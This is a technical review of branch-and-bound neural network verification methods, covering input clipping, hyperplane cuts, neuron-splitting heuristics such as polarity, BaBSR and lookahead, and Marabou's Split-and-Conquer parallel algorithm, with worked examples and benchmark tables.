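Relaxed clipping keeps the region a box, so it usually leaves in some inputs that violate the constraint. Complete clipping uses the constraint directly to tighten the bounds on each neuron's value z. Suppose g(x) ≤ 0 at every input the verifier still has to check. Then z ≤ z − β·g(x) for any multiplier β ≥ 0, so the maximum of z − β·g(x) over the box is a valid upper bound on z. The best multiplier is either zero or a value at which the coefficient of some input becomes zero. The verifier sorts these values and finds the best one in O(n log n) time for n inputs.

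Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network. Its inputs are x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1], and its neurons are z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7. The property is that ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) is never negative. They consider the part in which neuron 1 is inactive (z1 ≤ 0).

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7. This lowers the upper limit on z2 from 5 to about −2.71, which makes neuron 2 inactive. The upper limit on z1 falls only from 22 to 2, because the box still contains the point (1, 5/7), where z1 = 2. Complete clipping gives the exact upper limit for each neuron, 0 for z1 and −3 for z2. The multiplier for z2 is 5, which gives z2 − 5·z1 = 34·x2 − 37, and this is at most −3.

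With complete clipping, both neurons are inactive, so the output is 0 and the property holds in this part. With relaxed clipping, Zhou and colleagues obtain a lower limit of only −2 because they fix the slope of every lower line at 1. A slope of 0 for neuron 1 raises the limit to 0, so a verifier that optimised its slopes could prove the property with either kind of clipping.

When there are several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time, so the search can stop before reaching the best limit. In the running example, if both neurons are active, then y = 2·x1 is at least 0, because x1 is the average of z1 and z2. Proving this requires a multiplier of 1 on both constraints. Starting from zero, changing either multiplier alone does not improve on −2, the limit from the box.

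On one hard ACAS Xu query, complete clipping on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, capped at ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds. The average error in the bounds was about the same for both.

### Results with input splitting

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three VNN-COMP benchmarks that alpha-beta-CROWN solves by input splitting: ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability of neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks for tasks in computer systems, such as database indexing). The table gives subqueries in millions and total times in seconds. The last version uses both kinds of clipping.

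| Version | ACAS Xu, subqueries | ACAS Xu, time | lsnc, subqueries | lsnc, time | nn4sys, subqueries | nn4sys, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7.15 | 281 | 142.3 | 115 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed, before the cut | 3.12 | 151 | 92.4 | 99 | 2.69 | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, after the cut | 2.56 | 150 | 66.4 | 98 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Relaxed and complete | 1.53 | 169 | 5.3 | 84 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

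Complete clipping always gave the fewest subqueries, 79% fewer than without clipping on ACAS Xu and 96% fewer on lsnc. It was the fastest version only on lsnc, where adding it to relaxed clipping cut the number of subqueries by a factor of 12 but made the average subquery take 11 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed only 7% of the subqueries left after relaxed clipping, and each one took 2.6 times as long.

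One query accounts for most of the reduction in subqueries on ACAS Xu. Without clipping, it needed 5.47 million of the 7.15 million subqueries, and with complete clipping it needed 112,000. On the easier queries, the average number of subqueries fell from 12,600 to 6,350, while the mean time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. Clipping also solved one hard query that alpha-beta-CROWN could not finish within the time limit, taking 7 to 9 seconds depending on the version of clipping. It did not change the number of solved queries on the other two benchmarks.

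The time saved on ACAS Xu is also smaller than it appears in the table. The 281 seconds without clipping apparently come from the 2024 competition, so the hardware or settings may have differed. In the query-by-query measurements by Zhou and colleagues, the same 138 queries add up to only about 160 seconds, close to the 150 seconds that relaxed clipping needed for 139.

The strongest results come from much harder queries about the stability of a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. The system has only six inputs, but the input region covers a large range of positions and speeds. Without clipping, alpha-beta-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping proved the property in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subqueries, and complete clipping proved it in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished,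 after 29 hours.

### Clipping with neuron splitting

A verifier can also use clipping when it splits on the state of a neuron. Such a split gives a linear constraint on the inputs rather than a box. In the part where the neuron is inactive, its linear lower bound must be zero or less at every input. In the part where the neuron is active, its linear upper bound must be at least zero at every input. These constraints accumulate as the verifier splits on more neurons.

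Relaxed clipping has little effect here if the network has many inputs. In the example, assuming neuron 1 is inactive gives x1 + x2 ≤ 0. This excludes half the square, but the smallest box around the rest is still the whole square, because each input can reach 1 if the other is −1. With n inputs of equal weight and range, a constraint shrinks the box only if it limits the weighted sum to the lowest 1/n of its range. For colour images with 3,072 input values, that is about 0.03% of the range. Complete clipping avoids this problem because it does not replace the constraint with a box.

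Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN and BICCOS, two neuron-splitting methods of alpha-beta-CROWN, and ran both methods with and without clipping on the same hardware. BICCOS also adds cutting planes that it infers during the search. The second column gives the largest number of queries that any verifier could prove, according to Zhou and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Upper limit | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping |
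|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| cifar100-2024 | 168 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 157 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 |
| Total | 426 | 334 | 351 | 347 | 366 |

Clipping proved about 5% more queries with either method. On cifar100-2024 with β-CROWN, it cut the average number of subqueries per proved query from 1,536 to 153, but the average time only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. These averages cover slightly different sets of queries because β-CROWN proved more queries with clipping. Clipping also works with activation functions other than ReLU. On a small vision transformer, an image classifier that contains softmax layers, it raised the share of proved queries from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

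Applying complete clipping to every neuron can be slower than applying it to a selection. On a CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved 86 queries in an average of 4.2 seconds when it clipped 20 selected neurons per layer. Clipping every neuron instead cut the number of subqueries by more than half, but the average time rose to 8.2 seconds and one query timed out. On lsnc, however, the total time fell steadily as Zhou and colleagues clipped more neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 seconds with all.

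### Cuts along arbitrary hyperplanes

A box has sides parallel to the input axes, but the boundary between a neuron's two phases usually runs at an angle. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example in which this mismatch prevents ordinary input splitting from finishing. The network has inputs x1 and x2 in [0, 1] and computes x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), which equals the larger of the two inputs. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.

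After n halvings of x1, linear bounds on the piece next to x1 = 1 still allow an output of 1 + 1/(2^n + 1). The excess over 1 shrinks with every split but never reaches zero. Splitting x2 as well doesn't help, because the box that touches the corner (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of the line x1 = x2, and its bound stays above 1. Ordinary input splitting finishes if the property leaves some margin, such as requiring an output of at most 1.01.

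A single cut along x1 = x2 settles the query. On one side the neuron is active and the output is x2, and on the other it is inactive and the output is x1. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such cuts as follows:

1. It picks an unstable neuron and takes the neuron's linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the inputs.
2. It forms up to three parts. In one the lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is active. In another the upper bound is at most zero, so the neuron is inactive. Any inputs between the two cuts form a third part, where the neuron stays undecided.
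3. It changes the coordinates of each part so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and an LP solver finds the range of each new coordinate. These LPs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are small.
4. It propagates bounds in the new coordinates and then again in the original ones, and keeps the tightest limits from both runs and from earlier cuts.

The second run can be essential. In the example, the new coordinates show that the neuron is active on one side of the cut, but they give an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Once the neuron is fixed as active, the output in the original coordinates is x2, which is at most 1.

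Hyperplane cuts can lead to more parts than cuts on a single input. On the running example, cutting along x1 + x2 = 0 makes neuron 1 stable on both sides. The inactive side gives y ≤ 2, but the active side gives only y ≤ 3 because neuron 2 still ranges over [−2, 2]. The verifier has to cut the active side again along x1 = x2, so the proof has three parts. Cutting at x1 = 0 needs only two parts because it tightens the lines of both neurons. For neurons in the first layer, hyperplane cuts produce the same parts as splitting on the neuron's state.

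Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that cuts one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subqueries than ReluVal on 94% of the queries. It did so on all 39 queries for the property about an intruder directly ahead, and its proof for one of them used 64 parts instead of 33,000. It also did so on 86% of the 44 queries for the property about a distant, slower intruder, and the number of parts for one of them fell from about 622,000 to 17,500.

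However, DCut was faster on only 12% of the queries, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the time spent on LPs. The hyperplanes may not account for all of the reduction in subqueries, because DCut also takes its linear relaxation from Neurify, a later tool than ReluVal, and reuses neuron limits from earlier cuts. Hjort and Rezine do not report testing an axis-parallel version with the same bounds, which would have separated these effects. They also did not compare DCut with alpha-beta-CROWN or Marabou. They suspect that hyperplane cuts are most useful when a property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, and suggest using faster methods for other properties.

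## Splitting on the state of a neuron

A verifier can pick an unstable neuron and treat its two phases as separate subqueries, instead of cutting the input region. One subquery assumes that the neuron is inactive, which adds z ≤ 0 and a = 0, and the other assumes that it is active, which adds z ≥ 0 and a = z. Every input satisfies at least one assumption, so the subqueries together cover the original query. Inputs with z = 0 belong to both, which is harmless because both phases give a = 0 there.

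### What each assumption adds

On the example network, splitting on neuron 1 and then on neuron 2 gives these linear bounds:

| Assumption | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Both active | 2·x1 | 2 |

As in the MIP solver's search, the first split settles only the inactive part, and splitting the active part on neuron 2 finishes the proof. The final proof has three subqueries, and the verifier bounds five in total. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gave a proof with only two subqueries, and the verifier bounded three in total.

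An assumption about one neuron can also tighten the bounds of others. If neuron 1 is inactive, a1 is 0 and y is at most 2, so the upper limit on the extra neuron z3 = y − 2.75 falls from 1.25 to −0.75, which makes neuron 3 inactive too. If neuron 1 is active, the interval upper limit is still 1.25, so neuron 3 stays unstable.

Which neuron is split first can therefore matter. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small network with x1 in [−1, 1], x2 in [0, 1] and output ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(2·x1). The query asks for an output of −0.5 or less. If the neuron with input 2·x1 is inactive, then x1 ≤ 0, so x1 − x2 ≤ 0 as well. Both neurons then output 0, and this part is UNSAT without another split. Starting with the neuron with input x1 − x2 is less effective, because its inactive part shows only that x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the 2·x1 neuron undecided. Swisa and Katz write that the active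 part also leaves the 2·x1 neuron undecided, but x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0 in that part, which forces the neuron to be active.

Unlike input splitting, neuron splitting always terminates. Once every unstable neuron is fixed to one phase, the network is linear and an LP can decide the subquery exactly, even if the property holds with no margin. For this to work, the solver must keep each split's assumption (z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0) as a constraint. Zhou and colleagues also use these constraints for clipping after a neuron split.

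The same idea works for other functions made of linear pieces. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) added it to Marabou for the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. The two pieces have different values at zero, so the two cases of the split must not overlap. The solver uses z ≥ 0 for one case and z ≤ −ε for the other, and its answer is reliable only if the constant ε is small enough that the gap between them doesn't matter.

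The main advantage of neuron splitting is that the number of inputs has little effect on it. In experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2020, Marabou divided each query by input or by neuron, then split on neurons within each part. Dividing by neuron solved 203 of 300 MNIST queries and 181 of 200 TinyTaxiNet queries, while dividing by input solved 97 and 144. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, dividing by input was slightly better, solving 175 of 180 queries compared with 170.

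### Polarity

Wu and colleagues choose neurons by polarity, which measures how evenly a neuron's bounds lie around zero:

p = (l + u)/(u − l)

For an unstable neuron, the polarity p lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 for z1 and z2, whose bounds are −2 and 2. For z3, interval bounds of −2.75 and 1.25 give p = −1.5/4 = −0.375. If α-CROWN has narrowed those bounds to −2.75 and 0.25, p is about −0.83.

If the polarity p is close to 1, the active part keeps nearly the whole range of z, so it may be almost as hard as the original query, while the inactive part will probably be easy. A polarity near 0 suggests two parts of similar difficulty and a loose relaxation. The largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is −l·u/(u − l) = (u − l)·(1 − p²)/4, so among neurons with equally wide bounds, this gap is widest at p = 0.

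Neurons in early layers affect more of the network, so Wu and colleagues consider only the first 5% of the undecided neurons and pick the one with polarity closest to 0. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are undecided, the first 5% is 15 neurons, all in the first layer.

The solver searches the active phase first if p is positive and the inactive phase first if p is negative, because the phase with the wider range is more likely to contain a counterexample. For z3, this rule picks the inactive phase, which is the only possible one. Iterative propagation instead tries the narrower phase first.

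Adding this direction rule to an otherwise unchanged configuration raised the number of solved queries from 559 to 566 out of 680. Four of the seven extra answers were counterexamples on MNIST networks. The other three were UNSAT, even though an UNSAT proof has to cover both phases. Marabou also uses the rule to repair violated ReLU constraints, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this changes which neurons it later splits on. On ACAS Xu, Marabou found the same 45 counterexamples with the rule as without it, but took 5,480 seconds instead of 4,884.

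Polarity takes almost no time to compute, but it doesn't account for the width of the bounds or the neuron's effect on the output. If the output were a1 + 0.01·a2, neurons 1 and 2 would still both have polarity 0, though neuron 2 would hardly affect the output.

### Estimating the effect on the output bound

BaBSR, FSB and DEEPSPLIT estimate how much a split would improve the bound on the output.

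BaBSR works from the bound that the verifier has already computed, which is a sum that includes terms from each unstable neuron. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which adapts the rule to global robustness, explains that a neuron's terms indicate how much splitting that neuron would help. The main term for an upper bound is the neuron's coefficient times the gap −l·u/(u − l), because fixing the neuron's phase removes the gap. BaBSR also accounts for the constant in the neuron's weighted sum.

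In the example, those constants are 0, so both neurons score 1. With output a1 + 0.01·a2, the scores would be 1 and 0.01. The estimate can be too optimistic, since splitting on neuron 1 lowers the bound by 1 in the inactive part but not at all in the active part. Fixing the neuron as active removes the gap but doubles the slope of its line from 1/2 to 1, and the score leaves out the effect of this slope change on the terms that depend on the inputs.

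Strong branching avoids such errors by trying every possible split and bounding both parts, but this takes too long on a large network. Filtered smart branching (FSB) tries only the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, using a fast bounding method, and picks the one that gives the best bounds. In the example, it would find limits of 2 and 3 for either neuron, showing that one split is not enough. Akinwande and colleagues report that a version with a short list is the default in alpha-beta-CROWN. They also describe a similar rule for smooth functions such as sigmoid, which estimates the improvement from a split using linear bounds carried straight back from the candidate neuron to the input.

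DEEPSPLIT adds an estimate of the indirect effect, which is the improvement from tighter relaxations of later neurons. Suppose the output is a3 and the verifier uses interval bounds for z3. The upper line is then a3 ≤ 0.3125·y, and y ≤ 3 gives a limit of 0.94. If neuron 1 is inactive, y is at most 2, and the same line gives 0.625. This reduction is the direct effect. But neuron 3 is also inactive in that case, so the true limit is 0. A rule that keeps the later lines fixed misses the further reduction from 0.625 to 0.

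### Lookahead branching

One split may show little progress even if the next would finish the proof. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two splits in a row before committing to the first. The steps are:

1. Select a few candidate neurons with a fast rule.
2. For each candidate, assume each phase in turn and propagate bounds.
3. In each part, choose a second neuron with an ordinary rule such as BaBSR, split on it, and propagate again.
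4. Score the resulting parts, combine the scores, and restore the solver's state.
5. Split on the candidate with the best score.

FSB is the special case with one trial split instead of two. The trials take time, so Davis and colleagues use lookahead only for the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subqueries.

Marabou bases the score on the number of neurons that each part fixes. If the two parts fix m and n neurons, the score is m·n/(m + n + 1), which favours an even split. Fixing five neurons in each part scores about 2.3, while fixing nine in one part and one in the other scores about 0.8. In alpha-beta-CROWN, the score measures the improvement in bounds instead.

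In the three-neuron example, a single trial split on neuron 1 fixes neuron 3 in the part where neuron 1 is inactive and fixes nothing in the part where it is active, so the score is 0. After a second trial split, on neuron 2, neuron 3 is inactive in all four resulting parts. The score becomes positive if the count includes every neuron fixed since the start of the trial.

Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou on 2,355 queries, with four processor cores and 30 minutes per query. They compared it with BaBSR and pseudo-impact, a Marabou rule that tracks how much splits on each neuron have reduced the total violation of the ReLU constraints. The NAP queries use input regions defined by which neurons are active.

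| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

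The reported gain of up to 57% more solved queries comes from the NAP benchmark with BaBSR. Over all the benchmarks, the gain is 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result also depends heavily on one setting, apparently the number of levels that use lookahead. Marabou solved 47 queries with five levels but only 36 with four, six or eight, which is still more than the 30 it solved with BaBSR alone.

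The overhead of lookahead matters mainly on easy queries. One NAP query took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, of which the trials took 2.17. On a hard NN4Sys query, the trials took 7 seconds, but the total time fell from 538 seconds to 66.

In alpha-beta-CROWN, the baseline was FSB, which already includes one trial split. On 1,072 image-classification queries, lookahead solved 619 and FSB solved 617. Lookahead reduced the mean time on UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound by 7.5% to 22%, depending on the network.

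### Lemmas from trial splits

A trial split can also yield facts that hold for the whole query. Every input falls into one of the two parts, so the looser of the two limits on a neuron is valid everywhere. In the example, the trial on neuron 1 alone gives z3 ≤ −0.75 in one part and z3 ≤ 0.25 in the other, which proves only that z3 ≤ 0.25 overall. After the second trial split, the limit is −0.75 in every part. Neuron 3 is then inactive over the whole square, so the solver can fix it permanently, whichever neuron it splits on next.

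In Marabou, these lemmas did not change the number of NAP queries solved. On NN4Sys, they cut the mean time from 148 to 115 seconds, with 80 queries solved with or without them. Davis and colleagues left them out of alpha-beta-CROWN, arguing that they would be unsound because CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split. But a looser bound is still valid, and a verifier can keep the old bound if it is tighter.

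A follow-up, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), does use lemmas in both verifiers. Before the search, the solver tries both phases of every unstable neuron, with a limited bound computation for each. If this shows that a phase is impossible, the solver fixes the neuron in the other phase. If a phase forces the phase of a second neuron, the solver records an implication. In the example, if neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 3 must be inactive, so if neuron 3 is active, neuron 1 must be active.

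The solver uses these implications in three ways:

- It discards a subquery whose assumptions contradict them, without computing any bounds.
- It repeats the trials when it has fixed more neurons for the whole query.
- It shortens the cuts it learns during the search. A cut is a list of phases that cannot all occur together. If a cut contains "neuron 1 inactive" and "neuron 3 inactive", the second is redundant, and the shorter cut rules out more subqueries.

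The baselines were recent versions of both verifiers that already learned cuts. Marabou had 20 minutes per query and alpha-beta-CROWN between 200 and 360 seconds. SafeNLP contains networks that process text.

| Verifier and benchmark | UNSAT, baseline | UNSAT, with lemmas | SAT, baseline | SAT, with lemmas | Share of time spent on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 | 2.6% |
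| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 | under 0.1% |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, three CIFAR-10 networks | 274 | 279 | 264 | 264 | 0.2–2% |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 43 | 43 | 6% |

Marabou proved between 10% and 34% more queries UNSAT, a much more consistent gain than lookahead gave as a splitting rule. However, it found 21 fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP, which Davis and Wu attribute to a change in the order of the search. The gain for alpha-beta-CROWN was about 2%. On one CIFAR-10 network, the lemmas cut the average number of subqueries from 9,096 to 2,652, but reduced the mean time on UNSAT queries only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

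### Learned splitting rules

A user who has many queries about the same network can train a model to choose the splits. An early example, *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, using the network under verification as the input graph. Davis and colleagues point out that such models need training beforehand and tend to depend on the kind of queries in their training data.

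Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each split, the agent receives the bounds of the undecided neurons, their scores under existing rules, and general information such as the current search depth. It then chooses a neuron to split and the phase to explore first. Training from scratch took too long and gave no speedup, so the agent first learns to imitate polarity, BaBSR and other rules, then continues learning by trial and error.

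The agent receives a penalty for each split once the solver has finished with the resulting parts. The penalty is the number of splits needed, including this one, divided by the maximum, which is 2^k − 1 for k undecided neurons. In the two-neuron example, splitting on neuron 1 takes two splits in total out of a possible three, so the penalty is 2/3. When many neurons are undecided, the penalty is very small (only 0.001 for 1,000 splits with 20 undecided neurons), so the agent gets little information about its choices near the start of a search.

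The tests used Marabou on ACAS Xu networks, with one processor and a one-hour limit per query. Every version used pseudo-impact for the first three splits. Timeouts count as one hour in the mean times.

| Rule | Safety, solved (of 170) | Safety, mean time (s) | Robustness, solved (of 2,970) | Robustness, mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
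| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

The learned rule was 10% faster than polarity on the safety queries and 6% faster on the robustness queries. Swisa and Katz trained a separate agent on about 5% of the queries in each group, which took around two hours per agent. At the measured savings, the time saved matches the training time after about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries. The experiments did not include FSB, lookahead or any other verifier. The robustness queries all concerned a single network, so it is unclear whether the approach would help on larger networks.

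### The order of subqueries

After choosing a split, the verifier must also select which waiting subquery to examine next. The order matters mainly for SAT queries, where the search can stop at the first counterexample.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which ranks subqueries by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. The score is the average of two numbers. One is the number of splits so far divided by the total number of neurons. The other is the amount by which the current bound fails to prove the property, divided by the largest such amount. In a network with 3,172 neurons, 20 splits add only 0.003 to the score, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the bound.

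One version of Oliva always picks the highest-scoring part. The other uses simulated annealing, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring part at random, but less often as the search goes on. This reduces the risk of getting stuck in a part that looks promising but isn't.

The tests covered 690 robustness queries on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and allowed 1,000 seconds for each query. The main baseline used the same LP-based bounds and splitting rule, DEEPSPLIT, but examined subqueries in the order it created them.

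| Networks | Queries | Baseline | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | 512 | 115 | 176 | 190 | 377 | 358 |
| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

Oliva solved nearly twice as many queries as the baseline, with almost all of the gain on CIFAR-10. Its median speedup was about 2.2, but individual queries ranged from 81 times faster to 50 times slower. The slowdowns show that reordering can reduce performance, although the paper argues that it should not.

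The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is less informative because the listed hardware, an eight-core processor with no graphics card, puts a verifier designed for graphics processors at a disadvantage. Many users search for counterexamples before they start branch and bound. In Davis and Wu's experiments, alpha-beta-CROWN's initial attack found every counterexample it reported, so branch and bound produced no SAT answers that a better order could have sped up. Oliva's ordering is therefore most likely to help when such an attack misses a counterexample that exists.

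## Dividing a query among processors in Marabou

The parts of a split query are independent, so different processors can solve them at the same time. The main difficulty is that the time each part will take is not known in advance. If a verifier cuts a query into eight parts for eight processors, seven may finish within seconds while the eighth takes an hour. Marabou's parallel mode, Split-and-Conquer, therefore gives every part a time limit and divides any part that exceeds it. Wu and colleagues described the algorithm in the 2020 paper that also introduced polarity and iterative propagation. Split-and-Conquer was inspired by Cube-and-Conquer, which solves hard problems in Boolean logic by fixing some of the variables in different ways and solving the resulting cases in parallel.

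### The Split-and-Conquer algorithm

The algorithm has four settings:

- N0, the number of parts at the start
- T0, the time limit for each of those parts
- N, the number of pieces it makes from a part that times out
- F, the factor by which the time limit then grows

It works as follows:

1. Divide the query into N0 parts and put each one in a queue with the limit T0.
2. Take the next part from the queue and run the solver on it until it answers or reaches the limit.
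3. If the answer is SAT, stop and return SAT for the whole query.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, discard the part.
5. If the solver runs out of time, divide the part into N pieces and put each one in the queue with a limit F times as long.
6. Repeat from step 2. When no parts remain, return UNSAT.

Each processor runs a worker that repeats steps 2 to 5. With several workers, the answer can be UNSAT only once the queue is empty and all workers have finished, because a worker may still be processing a part that later times out and produces new pieces.

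In the running example, the query is whether any input in the square gives y ≥ 2.75. Suppose that N0 is 1, N is 2, and the time limit is just long enough to compute linear bounds once. On the whole square, the solver gets y ≤ 3 and runs out of time. The algorithm then cuts the square at x1 = 0, and linear bounds rule out both halves, so it returns UNSAT after three solver calls. If the threshold were 1.9 instead, the right half would contain a counterexample at (1, 0), where y is 2. The worker that found it would end the whole run, even if another worker was still searching the left half.

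Marabou can divide a query by splitting the range of an input or by fixing the phase of a neuron chosen by polarity. It now also includes the lookahead rule of Davis and colleagues. The choice of how to divide the query affects only how the parts are created, and the solver runs its usual search within each part.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues set N0 to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. T0 was one second for every ten neurons, so the time limits for an ACAS Xu network were 30 seconds, 45, 67.5 and so on. Ten timeouts in a row take 3,400 seconds and eleven take 5,130, so in a one-hour run the algorithm can divide the same region at most ten times after the initial partition. A smaller T0 or F makes it divide regions sooner, and a larger N makes it divide them into more parts. With an infinite T0, it keeps the initial partition throughout.

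### Soundness, completeness and termination

Split-and-Conquer is sound and complete if the solver it calls is sound and complete and the division is exhaustive, meaning that every possible counterexample in a part also belongs to at least one of its pieces. A counterexample from any piece is then a counterexample to the original query, and if every piece is UNSAT, no counterexample exists. Pieces may overlap, which only wastes some time, but a gap between them could make the algorithm miss a counterexample. For example, cutting the square into x1 ≤ −0.01 and x1 ≥ 0.01 would leave the strip between them unsearched.

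Wu and colleagues state that the algorithm eventually stops if F is greater than 1 and the solver and the division satisfy some modest assumptions. For example, suppose the solver can finish any part within some fixed time. The time limit grows with every division, so it eventually exceeds this fixed time, after which no part times out. If F = 1, the limit doesn't grow, and the parts of a hard region could keep timing out however small they get, because a smaller part isn't always easier to solve.

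### How much work the time limits waste

When a solver call times out, the algorithm discards that call's work and starts again on smaller pieces. Wu and colleagues prove that, on an UNSAT query, fewer than 1/N of all calls time out if N is no larger than N0.

The proof only requires counting the parts. Let t be the number of calls that time out. Every call works on a different part, and on an UNSAT query the algorithm has to solve or divide all of them. The initial partition creates N0 parts and each timeout creates N more, so

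number of calls = N0 + N·t

share of calls that time out = t/(N0 + N·t) < t/(N·t) = 1/N

if t is at least 1. If no call times out, the share is zero. In the example above, N0 = 1, N = 2 and t = 1, so one call in three times out, which is less than half. With N = 4, the share is always below 25%.

This argument doesn't use the condition that N is at most N0, so the bound also holds when the algorithm starts with a single part. Wu and colleagues need the condition because they represent the run as a tree and count its root, the undivided query, as an extra call that timed out. The bound can fail on a SAT query, where the run may end before the solver has tried all the pieces. For example, if the first call times out and the second finds a counterexample, half of the calls have timed out.

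The bound applies to the number of calls, not the time they take. A call that times out uses its whole limit, while a successful call may finish almost immediately. If one call times out after 5 seconds and its four pieces take 0.1 seconds each, the timeout accounts for only 20% of the calls but 93% of the time. If instead every successful call takes nearly its whole limit and all parts are divided the same number of times, timeouts take less than a sixth of the total time with N = 4 and F = 1.5.

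The time limit also affects how well the algorithm recovers from an uneven split. In the earlier example from Wu and colleagues, one choice of neuron gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. The table is based on two processors, N = 2, F = 1.5, and the assumption that dividing a part in two gives pieces that each take half as long.

| First time limit | 10 and 300: elapsed (s) | 10 and 300: processor time (s) | 150 and 160: elapsed (s) | 150 and 160: processor time (s) |
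|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 310 | 160 | 310 |
| 120 seconds | 270 | 430 | 275 | 550 |
| 200 seconds | 350 | 510 | 160 | 310 |

With a limit of 120 seconds, the uneven split finishes only 30 seconds sooner than without a limit, and the even split takes much longer because both parts time out just before they would have finished. With a limit of 200 seconds, the even split is unaffected, but the uneven one takes longer. Dividing again is more useful when many processors are idle. With eight processors and N = 8, the 300-second part would time out after 120 seconds and its eight pieces would take 37.5 seconds each, so the uneven split would finish after about 158 seconds.

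### The 2020 experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 680 queries described earlier, allowing one hour of elapsed time per query. The parallel versions had eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory, while the sequential version of Marabou had one core and 8 GB. They also ran Neurify, a 2018 verifier that can work in parallel, on eight cores.

The table shows the number of queries each version solved. The best combination divides by input on ACAS Xu and by neuron on the other networks. It also uses iterative propagation and the polarity rule for choosing which phase to explore first.

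| Networks | Inputs | Queries | Sequential | By input | By neuron | Best combination | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 1 | 5 | 45 | 17 | 42 | 37 | 43 | 45 |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 5 | 45 | 34 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 37 |
| ACAS Xu, properties 3 and 4 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| TinyTaxiNet, larger images | 2,048 | 100 | 95 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| TinyTaxiNet, smaller images | 128 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 81 | 84 | 89 |
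| MNIST, 10 layers × 10 neurons | 784 | 100 | 82 | 58 | 92 | 93 | 62 |
| MNIST, 10 × 20 | 784 | 100 | 39 | 22 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 784 | 100 | 30 | 17 | 59 | 65 | 60 |
| Total | | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 | 533 |

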